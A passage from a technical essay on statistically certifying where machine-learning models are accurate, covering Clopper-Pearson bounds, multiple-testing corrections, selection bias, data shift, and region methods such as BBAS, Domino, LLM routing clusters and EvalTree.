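This margin applies to a single region. If a list has 1,000 regions and each bound has a 5% chance of failing, up to 50 of them may fail on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides $\delta$ by the number of regions. All 1,000 bounds then hold at once with 95% confidence, but the margin for a region with 50 points grows to 31 percentage points.

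Hoeffding's margin is wider than necessary, because it is the same whether none of the 50 points are errors or half of them are. The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper-Pearson bound, uses the number of errors. With $k$ errors among $m$ points, the upper bound on the error rate is the largest $q$ for which $k$ or fewer errors would still have a probability of at least $\delta$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{m}{i}\, q^i (1-q)^{m-i} \;\ge\; \delta .$$

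Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) use this bound to compare neural networks in *Bound to Disagree*, and point out that no tighter one is possible because it computes the worst case exactly. If there are no errors, the certified precision is $\delta^{1/m}$. The table gives the certified precision at 95% confidence.

| Points inside | Errors | Regions in the claim | Hoeffding | Clopper-Pearson |
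|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1 | 82.7% | 94.2% |
| 50 | 0 | 1,000 | 68.5% | 82.0% |
| 50 | 5 | 1 | 72.7% | 80.1% |
| 50 | 5 | 1,000 | 58.5% | 64.9% |
| 500 | 0 | 1 | 94.5% | 99.4% |
| 500 | 0 | 1,000 | 90.0% | 98.0% |

The exact bound improves most on Hoeffding's inequality when a region has few errors, as the regions in a good list should. A computer can calculate it in no noticeable time, so there is little reason to use Hoeffding's inequality for counts of right and wrong predictions.

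Even the exact bound can't certify an accuracy above 94.2% from 50 points. To certify 99%, a region needs at least 299 points without an error. If the claim must hold for 1,000 regions at once, each needs 986 points, and for a million regions each needs 1,673. The points needed per region grow slowly, with the logarithm of the number of regions, but the total grows much faster, and 1,000 regions already require almost a million points.

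#### Searching for failures

The same problem arises when someone tests many regions for a high error rate. Chung and colleagues give the example of eight tests at the 5% level. If the model has no weak spots and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^8$, or 34%.

The tool Slice Finder uses a correction called α-investing. The search starts with an error budget. Each test draws on it, and each significant slice restores part of it. This keeps the expected number of false alarms below a set fraction, such as 5%, of the expected number of reported slices. Unlike the Bonferroni correction, α-investing doesn't require knowing the number of tests in advance, so it suits a search that stops once it has found enough slices. Slice Finder risks its whole budget on each test because it tests the largest candidates first, and most of the real problems are expected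 to be among them. A few early tests that find nothing significant could therefore leave little of the budget for later ones.

A few false alarms are acceptable in a list of suspected weak spots that someone will check anyway. The stricter Bonferroni correction is better for specifications that go to a verifier, because a single false specification can make the verifier reject a sound network.

### Regions drawn from the same data

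All these bounds hold only if the region and its statement were chosen without looking at the points used to measure accuracy. Jin and colleagues' proof starts from a fixed specification, but they derive each specification from the same data they use to measure its accuracy. With a tree, this can make the measured accuracy far too high, because the cuts are chosen to make the regions look pure on those data.

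Suppose there are 1,000 candidate regions with 50 points each, and every label is a coin flip. Whichever label is stated for a region will be right for half of the new points there. But in the region that looks purest, about 37 of the 50 points will have the same label by luck, a purity of 74%. Subtracting Hoeffding's margin for a single region would certify a precision of at least 57%, which is above the true 50%. Correcting for having chosen the best of 1,000 regions lowers the certified minimum to 43%, which is consistent with the true precision.

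The same correction can be applied to a tree, but it must cover far more candidates. With 78 features and 100 possible thresholds for each, fixed in advance, there are 15,600 possible bounds, since each threshold can be a lower or an upper bound. A leaf six cuts deep could then be any of up to $15{,}600^6$ boxes, or about $10^{25}$, with any of nine labels. Correcting for all of them gives a Hoeffding margin of 25 percentage points for a leaf with 500 points and 8 for a leaf with 5,000. Measuring the finished tree on fresh data reduces these margins to 8 and 3 percentage points for the same numbers of fresh points, because the correction only has to cover the tree's leaves, of which there are at most 64.

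A grid with cuts fixed in advance avoids most of this bias, because its cells can't adapt to the labels. But each cell's majority label still comes from the data. In a cell with 50 coin-flip labels, the majority label has an average share of 55.6%. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of possible labels corrects for this, and with two labels and 50 points it raises the margin from 17 to 19 percentage points.

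K-means doesn't use the labels either, so it can't select clusters because they happen to look pure. But it fits the clusters to a particular set of points, so new points in a cluster may be distributed somewhat differently from the old ones. Fitting the clusters to separate data easily avoids this. Those data need no labels, which leaves all the labelled points for measuring accuracy.

#### A bound applied to the wrong clusters

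This problem arose with k-means in one published bound. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) divides the space of inputs and labels into regions to bound the error of a whole trained network. The bound is the network's error on the training data plus a margin that depends on how the training points are spread over the regions.

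According to Bazinet and colleagues, Than and Phan found the regions by running k-means on the training set, which "seems to violate the statement of their theorem". Bazinet and colleagues therefore tried two valid alternatives on networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small photographs). Random clusters gave useless bounds. Clusters from a separate unlabelled set gave almost the same bounds as clusters from the training set, so the violation made little numerical difference here. That is plausible for k-means, which ignores labels, but it doesn't justify expecting the same of a tree that uses them.

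The valid bounds were still very loose. On MNIST, the network's test error was 0.5% and the bound was 87%. On CIFAR10, the test error was 6% and the bound was 91%, which is higher than the 90% error expected from random guessing among the ten classes.

In the current version of their paper, Than and Phan state that the partition must be independent of the training set. They also report new results, using 200 regions and 95% confidence, for 30 networks trained on ImageNet, a set of about 1.28 million photographs. For ResNet50 V1, which had a test error of 23.9%, the bound was 49.8% with random regions. It fell to 45.1% with random regions in the feature space of another network, and to 39.6% with k-means clusters from the validation set, which was not part of the training data. The 45.1% figure is doubtful if that other network was also trained on the ImageNet training images, as its standard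 version was.

These results confirm that clusters drawn on separate data can be valid and useful. But where held-out labels exist, measuring the error directly works much better. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 labelled images, so Hoeffding's margin is again 0.547 points. The error of ResNet50 V1 is therefore at most 24.4% with 95% confidence, provided nobody used those images to select the network. Than and Phan's method is meant for cases without a large labelled test set.

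### Measuring again on fresh data

For a list of regions, the direct method has three steps.

1. Draw the regions and choose their output constraints on one part of the data.
2. In a second part, count the points and the errors in each region.
3. Compute the Clopper-Pearson bound for each region, with $\delta$ divided by the number of regions.

Jin and colleagues could have certified their specifications on their existing test data. For intrusion detection, the tree made 288 errors on 798,114 test points. If those points are an independent sample, the exact bound certifies a precision of 99.96% for the whole list of specifications. But some small leaf could still be wrong every time, and the published counts aren't broken down by leaf.

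Extra inputs used to query a model for more measurements should come from the same source as the inputs it will receive in use. Points scattered evenly over a box are easier to generate, but precision on them can be very different from precision on real inputs, because real inputs may occupy only one corner of the box.

A minimum leaf size, set by the required precision, prevents regions that are too small to certify. Each of 1,000 leaves needs at least 986 points in the measuring sample to have a chance of being certified at 99% accuracy. If that sample is half as large as the one used to grow the tree, the minimum leaf size should be about 2,000 points. In practice it should be somewhat higher, because the counts vary by chance and a single error among 986 points is enough to miss the target. A high minimum also makes the regions coarser, so some leaves may have to mix labels to contain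 enough points.

A description can also make no statement about some leaves. *Evidence aggregation with ignorance in mind* (Breza, Chandrasekhar and Viviano, 2025) does this for the effects of an anti-poverty programme in six countries. Its method groups similar people and places but can set some aside for a fixed penalty, which represents the cost of collecting more data. It tends to set aside those whose estimated effects differ from the group's by more than sampling noise can explain.

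The depth of the tree was chosen by testing it on separate data. The final tree made predictions for eleven groups and withheld them for about 15% of the observations. When every observation had to receive a prediction, the tree split mainly by country and formed several small groups with extreme, unreliable predictions. Withholding statements from a list of specifications in this way lowers its coverage, but the remaining statements are more dependable.

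#### Uncertainty wrappers

*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes the uncertainty wrapper, a framework from the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering that includes these precautions. The wrapper treats a model as a black box and grows a decision tree to predict whether the model will err, using conditions that people can understand, such as rain, a dirty lens or the distance to a pedestrian. It then estimates the error rate in each leaf from a second data set, which must be representative of the intended use and must not have been used to grow the tree. The user chooses a confidence level, and the wrapper returns an upper bound on the probability of an error that holds with that confidence.

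A separate part of the wrapper estimates whether the input is within the model's intended use. For a model that recognises one country's traffic signs, it could check the car's GPS position.

Jöckel and Kläs earlier compared wrappers with deep ensembles, which estimate uncertainty from how much several separately trained networks disagree. They concluded that wrappers were especially useful under difficult conditions, such as limited training data. Wrappers are also easier to interpret, and their estimates have a statistical guarantee that deep ensembles generally lack.

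The tree's sharp borders can make the stated uncertainty jump where the actual risk hardly changes. If the tree splits on the distance to a pedestrian at 15 metres, for example, the stated uncertainty may jump between 14.9 and 15.1 metres. The bound still holds, because each leaf's figure is an average over all its points, but the figure can be too low for inputs near one edge of a leaf and too high near another.

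Gerber and colleagues tested five ways to soften the borders between regions. One was a random forest, and the other four used fuzzy or soft trees, alone or in groups. These trees send each input down several branches with different weights. The task was to detect pedestrians in images from a driving simulator. They scored the estimated error probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between each estimate and what happened (1 for an error, 0 otherwise).

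All five methods smoothed the estimates, but some components of the Brier score improved while others got worse. Random forests were the most promising. The smoothed estimates were also slower to compute and harder to interpret, since up to 256 leaves can contribute to a single estimate in a fuzzy tree with eight levels. Gerber and colleagues call the choice a trade-off.

Another reason to keep the ordinary tree is that the exact binomial bound applies only to the error rate in one fixed set of points. A softened wrapper uses a weighted average over many leaves, so it would need another way to justify its upper bound.

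### When the data change

Every bound in this section assumes that the points used to measure accuracy and the new inputs are drawn independently from the same source. Jin and colleagues list a change in the data as a limitation of their method because it can invalidate the certified accuracy. Collecting more data from the old source does not fix this problem.

A statement's precision can drop when inputs shift within a region, even if the correct label for each input stays the same. Suppose a statement is right for 99% of the points in the left half of a region and 60% of those in the right half. If 90% of the points fall in the left half, precision is 95%, and a million points are enough to certify almost exactly that figure. If 90% of next year's inputs fall in the right half, precision drops to 64%. Such a shift has no effect when precision is the same throughout the region, which is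 another reason to prefer small, uniform regions when there are enough data to certify them.

The bound for each region still holds if some regions become more common and others rarer, as long as the mix of inputs within each region stays the same. The overall accuracy figure no longer holds after such a change, but one can recalculate it by weighting each region's accuracy by its new share of the inputs. Measuring those shares requires only unlabelled inputs.

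No such calculation is possible if the correct labels change. The intrusion-detection data date from 2017, and attackers have had years to change their methods since then. A new kind of attack could fall inside a box whose "benign" label was correct for every point in the old data. Its inputs may look ordinary, so a check of the intended use and a map of where the training data lie could both miss it.

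Points that depend on each other also weaken the bounds, even if nothing changes over time. In the network-speed task, consecutive inputs can share three of their four past speeds. A million such points contain less information than a million independent ones, so the true margin is wider than the formula gives. If the data was split at random, many of the points used to measure accuracy would also have near-copies among those used to draw the regions. Splitting such data by time or by recording is safer, because the measurement then at least resembles how the list will be used.

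After the data change, the regions can stay the same, but their accuracy bounds need new labelled points. If the model makes no errors on 299 recent points in a region, one can again certify at least 99% accuracy there, until the data change again.

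## What can be done when the inputs are images or text?

Images have many features, which is a difficulty but not the main one. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, since each pixel has a value for red, green and blue. That is about 37 times as many as in the radio task of Jin and colleagues, where the tree was already wrong more often than right.

A box drawn around all the photographs of cats in a large collection allows almost any value at nearly every pixel, because one photograph is black there and another is white. The box therefore contains almost every possible picture, including dogs and random noise. A tight box around one photograph, by contrast, may exclude the same photograph shifted by a few pixels. Verifiers use such boxes to check that slight changes in brightness don't alter the class, but each box describes only the surroundings of one image. Trees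 don't help either, because a cut such as "pixel 4,711 is brighter than 130" is meaningless to a reader. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* that closeness in pixel values often doesn't reflect whether two images show the same object.

Text has a similar problem. We can turn it into numbers by counting how often each word occurs, but "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" then have identical features. "It was dull" and "I nearly fell asleep" have no word in common, although they may express the same opinion of a film.

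### Moving the regions into an embedding

The usual solution is to draw the regions in an embedding space. An embedding is a vector that a neural network computes for an input. Google's Gecko, for example, turns a prompt into a vector of 768 numbers. Inputs with similar content usually get vectors that lie close together, so two sentences that share no words can be neighbours, as can two photographs of the same kind of dog in different poses.

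The drawback is that the axes have no names. "Coordinate 212 lies between −0.3 and 0.1" is a precise condition, but no engineer can agree or disagree with it. Readers need examples from each region or a description in words. Both can mislead, because the examples may share several properties and the description is a guess that someone has to check. Boxes and trees so lose their main advantage, readability, and most methods for images and text use clusters.

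The inputs that map into a box in an embedding also don't form a box. Yahiaoui and colleagues show that for fully connected networks with ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative, these inputs form a collection of flat-sided pieces. If $n$ of the box's intervals include both positive and negative values, there can be up to $2^n$ pieces, or about a million for $n = 20$. A verifier would have to analyse the embedding network together with the box.

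### Boxes around a network's activations

Boxes are still useful where nobody has to read them. Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring (BBAS), a method by Yahiaoui and colleagues, detects images unlike those in a classifier's training data. It does this by drawing boxes around activations, the numbers that the classifier's internal units compute.

1. Separate the training images by class.
2. For each image, record how often each channel in the chosen layers is active. A channel is a small pattern detector that the network applies at every position in the image.
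3. Cluster the images of each class on these shares.
4. Draw a bounding box around each cluster, using the shares, the lowest and highest value of each channel, and the layer just before the output.
5. For a new image, count how many features fall outside their bounds in each box of the predicted class. The lowest count is the anomaly score.

The number of clusters per class is the square root of the number of training images in that class. CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, has 5,000 training images per class, which gives 70 clusters of about 71 images each.

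Counting the features that are out of bounds is better than checking whether an image is inside a box, because ordinary new images also fall outside. In the CIFAR-10 network, the layer before the output has 512 features. If a new image comes from the same distribution as the 71 images in a cluster, each feature has a 2/72 chance of being out of bounds. On average, about 14 features are out of bounds, so an all-or-nothing test would probably reject most ordinary images.

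Yahiaoui and colleagues want clusters that are as spherical as possible without needing many of them. A box around a long, slanting cluster is large and mostly empty. If the points lie along the diagonal from 0 to 10 on two features, one box has an area of 100, while ten boxes around short stretches have a total area of 10. With ten features, the single box has a volume of $10^{10}$, while the ten smaller boxes have a total volume of 10.

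The clusters are built with complete linkage, which starts with single points and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose farthest points are closest together. K-means did worse, which the paper attributes to distances becoming less informative in many dimensions. K-means also favours compact clusters, so the roundness of the clusters can't fully explain why complete linkage did better. Complete linkage probably also helps because it limits the distance between a cluster's most extreme points, which determine the sides of the box. K-means can include a few distant points in a cluster if the average distance is low.

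The next table gives the AUC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher anomaly score than a random familiar one. "Far" images come from very different sources, such as handwritten digits or textures, and "near" images resemble the training data. The last column shows results for a variant that weights the scores of all classes by the classifier's probabilities, instead of using only the predicted class's score, as the basic method does.

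| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Nearest neighbours | BBAS, predicted class | BBAS, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 92.96% | 94.47% | 94.50% |
| | Near | 90.64% | 90.67% | 90.74% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 82.40% | 88.03% | 88.65% |
| | Near | 80.18% | 77.45% | 79.96% |
| ImageNet-1K | Far | 90.18% | 91.83% | 95.11% |
| | Near | 71.10% | 75.54% | 78.60% |

The boxes mostly outperform a method that stores the training images' activations and measures the distance to the nearest ones, and they need less storage. On ImageNet-1K, SCALE, which rescales activations and uses no regions, did better than the boxes, with 96.53% and 81.36%. The boxes are therefore a competitive way to decide where a description applies, much like the density tree in the section on trees, but a reader can't learn from them what kind of image lies inside.

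### Clustering with the errors included

To find where an image classifier fails, one can let its errors influence the clusters. The simplest way is to add each image's loss to its embedding as one more coordinate. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, found that this often failed, probably because the other coordinates drowned out the loss. Their method, also called Domino, instead fits a mixture model in which each cluster has its own distribution of embeddings, true labels and predictions. It maximises

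$$\sum_i \log \sum_j p_j \, N_j(z_i)\, P_j(y_i)^{\gamma}\, \hat P_j(\hat y_i)^{\gamma} ,$$

where $z_i$ is the embedding of input $i$, $y_i$ its true label and $\hat y_i$ the model's prediction. For cluster $j$, $p_j$ is its share of the data, $N_j$ a bell-shaped density over embeddings, and $P_j$ and $\hat P_j$ the probabilities of each label and each prediction.

The exponent $\gamma$ controls how much the labels and predictions influence the clusters. When $\gamma$ is zero, the clusters depend only on the embeddings. Eyuboglu and colleagues set it to 10, which has the same effect as observing every label and prediction ten times.

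Domino fits 25 clusters and reports those where the overall proportions of predicted and true labels differ most. It would miss a cluster with equally many errors in both directions, because the proportions would match. The starting clusters make this less likely, since each consists almost entirely of inputs with one true label and one prediction. When Eyuboglu and colleagues started from k-means on the embeddings instead, the final clusters mixed correct predictions with errors.

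#### What the errors added

Domino was tested in 1,235 settings with photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each setting used a data set constructed so that a model would do badly on a known group. Some groups were rare in the training data, some had many wrong labels, and some broke a correlation that the model had learned. For example, if most collapsed lungs in the training data appear with a chest drain, a model may rely on the drain and miss collapsed lungs without one. The main score is the share of a cluster's ten most typical members that belong to the known group.

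On rare and mislabelled groups in photographs, Domino scored 0.64, about twice as much as the next-best method, George. On groups that broke a correlation, a much simpler method scored highest. It sorts the inputs by true label and prediction, without clustering. This makes sense because collapsed lungs without a drain are mostly the cases labelled "collapsed" but predicted "healthy".

George clusters each true class separately, so it also uses labels. The comparison with Domino suggests that using predictions as well as true labels helps, although the two methods also compress the embeddings differently. Running Domino with $\gamma = 0$ would test more cleanly what the labels and predictions contribute.

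The choice of embedding mattered too. With simulated predictions on photographs, an embedding from CLIP, which is trained on pairs of images and captions, scored 0.57, about 0.09 more than an embedding from images alone. With real classifiers, the two embeddings did equally well, and both scored nearly 0.15 more than the classifier's own activations. A classifier that ignores some property of an image may not represent it, in which case clustering the activations cannot recover it. The gap was much smaller on groups that broke a correlation, where the classifier does represent the misleading feature.

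#### Putting a cluster into words

CLIP embeds images and phrases in the same space, which lets Domino describe its clusters in words. For each cluster, Domino subtracts the average embedding of the cluster's most common class from the cluster's own average, then finds the phrase that best matches the difference. The subtraction removes what all members of the class have in common.

For photographs, the top phrase was the group's correct name or a synonym in 35% of settings with rare groups, 41% with broken correlations and 39% with mislabelled groups. The correct name was among the top ten phrases in about half of the settings or slightly more. Because the top phrase is wrong more often than right, a team should test it on new images that fit the phrase before acting on it.

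Domino's clusters are also limited as regions because assigning an input to one requires its true label as well as its embedding, and with $\gamma = 10$ the label has a large influence. A user can organise past errors with the clusters, but can't directly use them to check whether a new, unlabelled image lies in a bad region. Judging the clusters by their error rates also makes little sense, since a method that groups errors together will produce groups full of errors. Eyuboglu and colleagues use a better test, which is whether a cluster's members belong to a known group.

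### Grouping prompts to choose a language model

Large language models differ in price and in what they are good at, so a company may want to send each prompt to the cheapest model that can handle it, which is called routing. *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2025) describes each model by its error rate in each cluster of prompts.

1. Run k-means on the embeddings of a large set of unlabelled prompts.
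2. Assign a smaller set of prompts with known answers to the clusters.
3. Run each model on the smaller set and record its error rate in each cluster.
4. For a new prompt, find its cluster and choose the model with the lowest sum of error rate and cost penalty.

Suppose a large model errs on 10% of maths prompts and 5% of translation prompts, and a small model errs on 40% and 8%. If the large model's extra cost counts as 10 percentage points of error, its total for maths is 20, against 40 for the small model, so maths prompts go to the large model. For translation its total is 15, against 8 for the small model, so those prompts go to the small model. Forming the clusters on one dataset and measuring the errors on another also avoids the bias discussed in the previous section.

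The method can route prompts poorly when a cluster mixes prompts that a model handles well with prompts that it handles badly. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove a bound on how many more errors it makes than the best possible routing. The bound grows with the difference between a model's chance of error on a single prompt and its average in the cluster. The same kind of variation, hidden by the cluster's average, causes the grouping loss.

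#### K-means against a learned assignment

A label-aware version of the method also keeps each model's error rates per cluster, but it learns how to assign prompts to clusters. A prompt can belong partly to several clusters, and training adjusts the shares to predict which prompts a set of training models answered correctly. The main test used EmbedLLM, a collection of benchmark questions with answers from 112 language models. Two thirds of the models were available for training, and the routers had to choose among the rest. Two further collections had 11 models each. Tests on the training models determined the number of clusters.

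K-means on the Gecko embeddings gave the best balance of accuracy and cost in most cases, so learning how to assign inputs to clusters brought no consistent gain. On EmbedLLM, k-means nearly matched a router trained on correctness labels from all the models, including the test models.

The advantage of grouping is clearer in a harder test. Jitkrittum and colleagues built routers from Chatbot Arena, a collection of conversations with users, and tested them on EmbedLLM. The "average accuracy" in the table is the area under the curve of accuracy against cost.

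| Grouping | Average accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One group for all prompts | 0.507 | 51.9% |
| Nearest labelled prompts | 0.472 | 52.1% |
| K-means on Gecko embeddings | 0.529 | 54.5% |
| K-means on seven attributes | 0.545 | 55.8% |

The gain over a single group was 2.6 percentage points in highest accuracy with embeddings and 3.9 with attributes. The attributes are yes-or-no properties related to difficulty, such as whether a prompt needs several steps of reasoning. A language model annotated the training prompts, and a small predictor then estimated the attributes of new prompts from their embeddings. Attributes restore named axes, and with seven attributes even a grid is practical, since two intervals per attribute make only 128 cells. The names are only as reliable as the annotations, but in this case the more readable attribute version also performed best when the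 data changed.

Grouping prompts without labels has become a standard approach to routing, and the survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference (2026)* treats it as a separate family of methods. One of these methods, The Avengers, combines small open-source models. It sends each prompt to the best models for its cluster, samples several answers and takes a majority vote.

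### A tree of skills

To improve a model, a developer needs to know what the inputs in each weak cluster have in common. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the inputs before clustering them. A language model writes a description of the skill each test question requires, leaving out the question's specific content, and the method embeds this description instead of the question. Two permutation questions can then be neighbours even if one is about books and the other about runners.

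EvalTree groups these embeddings with k-means, then splits each cluster the same way until each holds a single question. At each step it picks the number of clusters that gives the best separation. A language model then summarises the skills in each branch, working upwards from the individual questions. On the MATH set of competition problems, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, solved 75.1% of the questions about counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% of those about geometric relationships in trigonometry.

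EvalTree builds its tree without using the model's errors, then uses a binomial test to check whether accuracy in a branch is significantly below a threshold. It reports a branch only if all its sufficiently large sub-branches also fall below the threshold. Otherwise it searches further down the tree, so that it doesn't report "algebra" when only abstract algebra is weak. EvalTree doesn't correct for running many tests, so some reported branches could be due to chance. But when Zeng and colleagues assigned held-out questions to the nearest branches, accuracy in the weak branches was generally below the threshold too.

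Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two other methods. TextDiff shows a language model samples of failed and solved questions and asks it for possible weaknesses. QualEval sorts the questions into a flat list of skills, for example 20, without using the errors. On MATH and on 10,000 real user conversations, EvalTree found skills with lower model performance than those found by either method, in lists of 1 to 20 weaknesses. In another test, they simulated results with ten planted weaknesses. For most list lengths, EvalTree matched the planted weaknesses better than the other methods did at their best length.

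EvalTree, which ignores errors when forming groups, beat TextDiff, which starts from them. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using errors, because TextDiff uses only a sample of questions, while EvalTree can select branches of any size. It would be fairer to compare EvalTree with a tree of skills whose splits also use the errors. Zeng and colleagues suggest trees that depend on the model as future work.

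A weak branch can also reveal a fault in the labels. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, the much weaker models Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B ranked above GPT-4 in a branch about inclusive and ethical communication. Many of the prompts in that branch were toxic requests, and GPT-4 ranked lower partly because voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused.

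### Do the groups suit another model?

The case for label-aware grouping is weaker for prompts than for tables of numbers. One likely reason is that a good embedding already places inputs with similar demands close together, so clusters have a better chance of matching the errors. Another is that labelled prompts are often scarce compared with the number of coordinates. If we choose the best split among Gecko's 768 coordinates using only 100 labelled questions, that split could fit the errors by chance, as with the coin-flip regions in the previous section. This risk is smaller when each group has many labelled examples, so using the errors to form groups becomes more attractive.

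Groups formed without using models' errors are also easier to reuse across models. The routing clusters worked for more than 30 language models that were not used to form them, and Zeng and colleagues used one tree to rank 64 models in every branch. To add a model, a team only has to run it on the labelled prompts and record its error rate in each group. The groups may still be too coarse if the new model's errors are concentrated in a small part of one group.

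Domino's clusters depend on one classifier's predictions, so a second classifier may do well in a cluster where the first does badly. The embedding can stay the same, but the clusters have to be fitted again for each classifier. BBAS boxes don't transfer to another network, because their bounds apply to one network's internal units, which have no fixed correspondence to another's.
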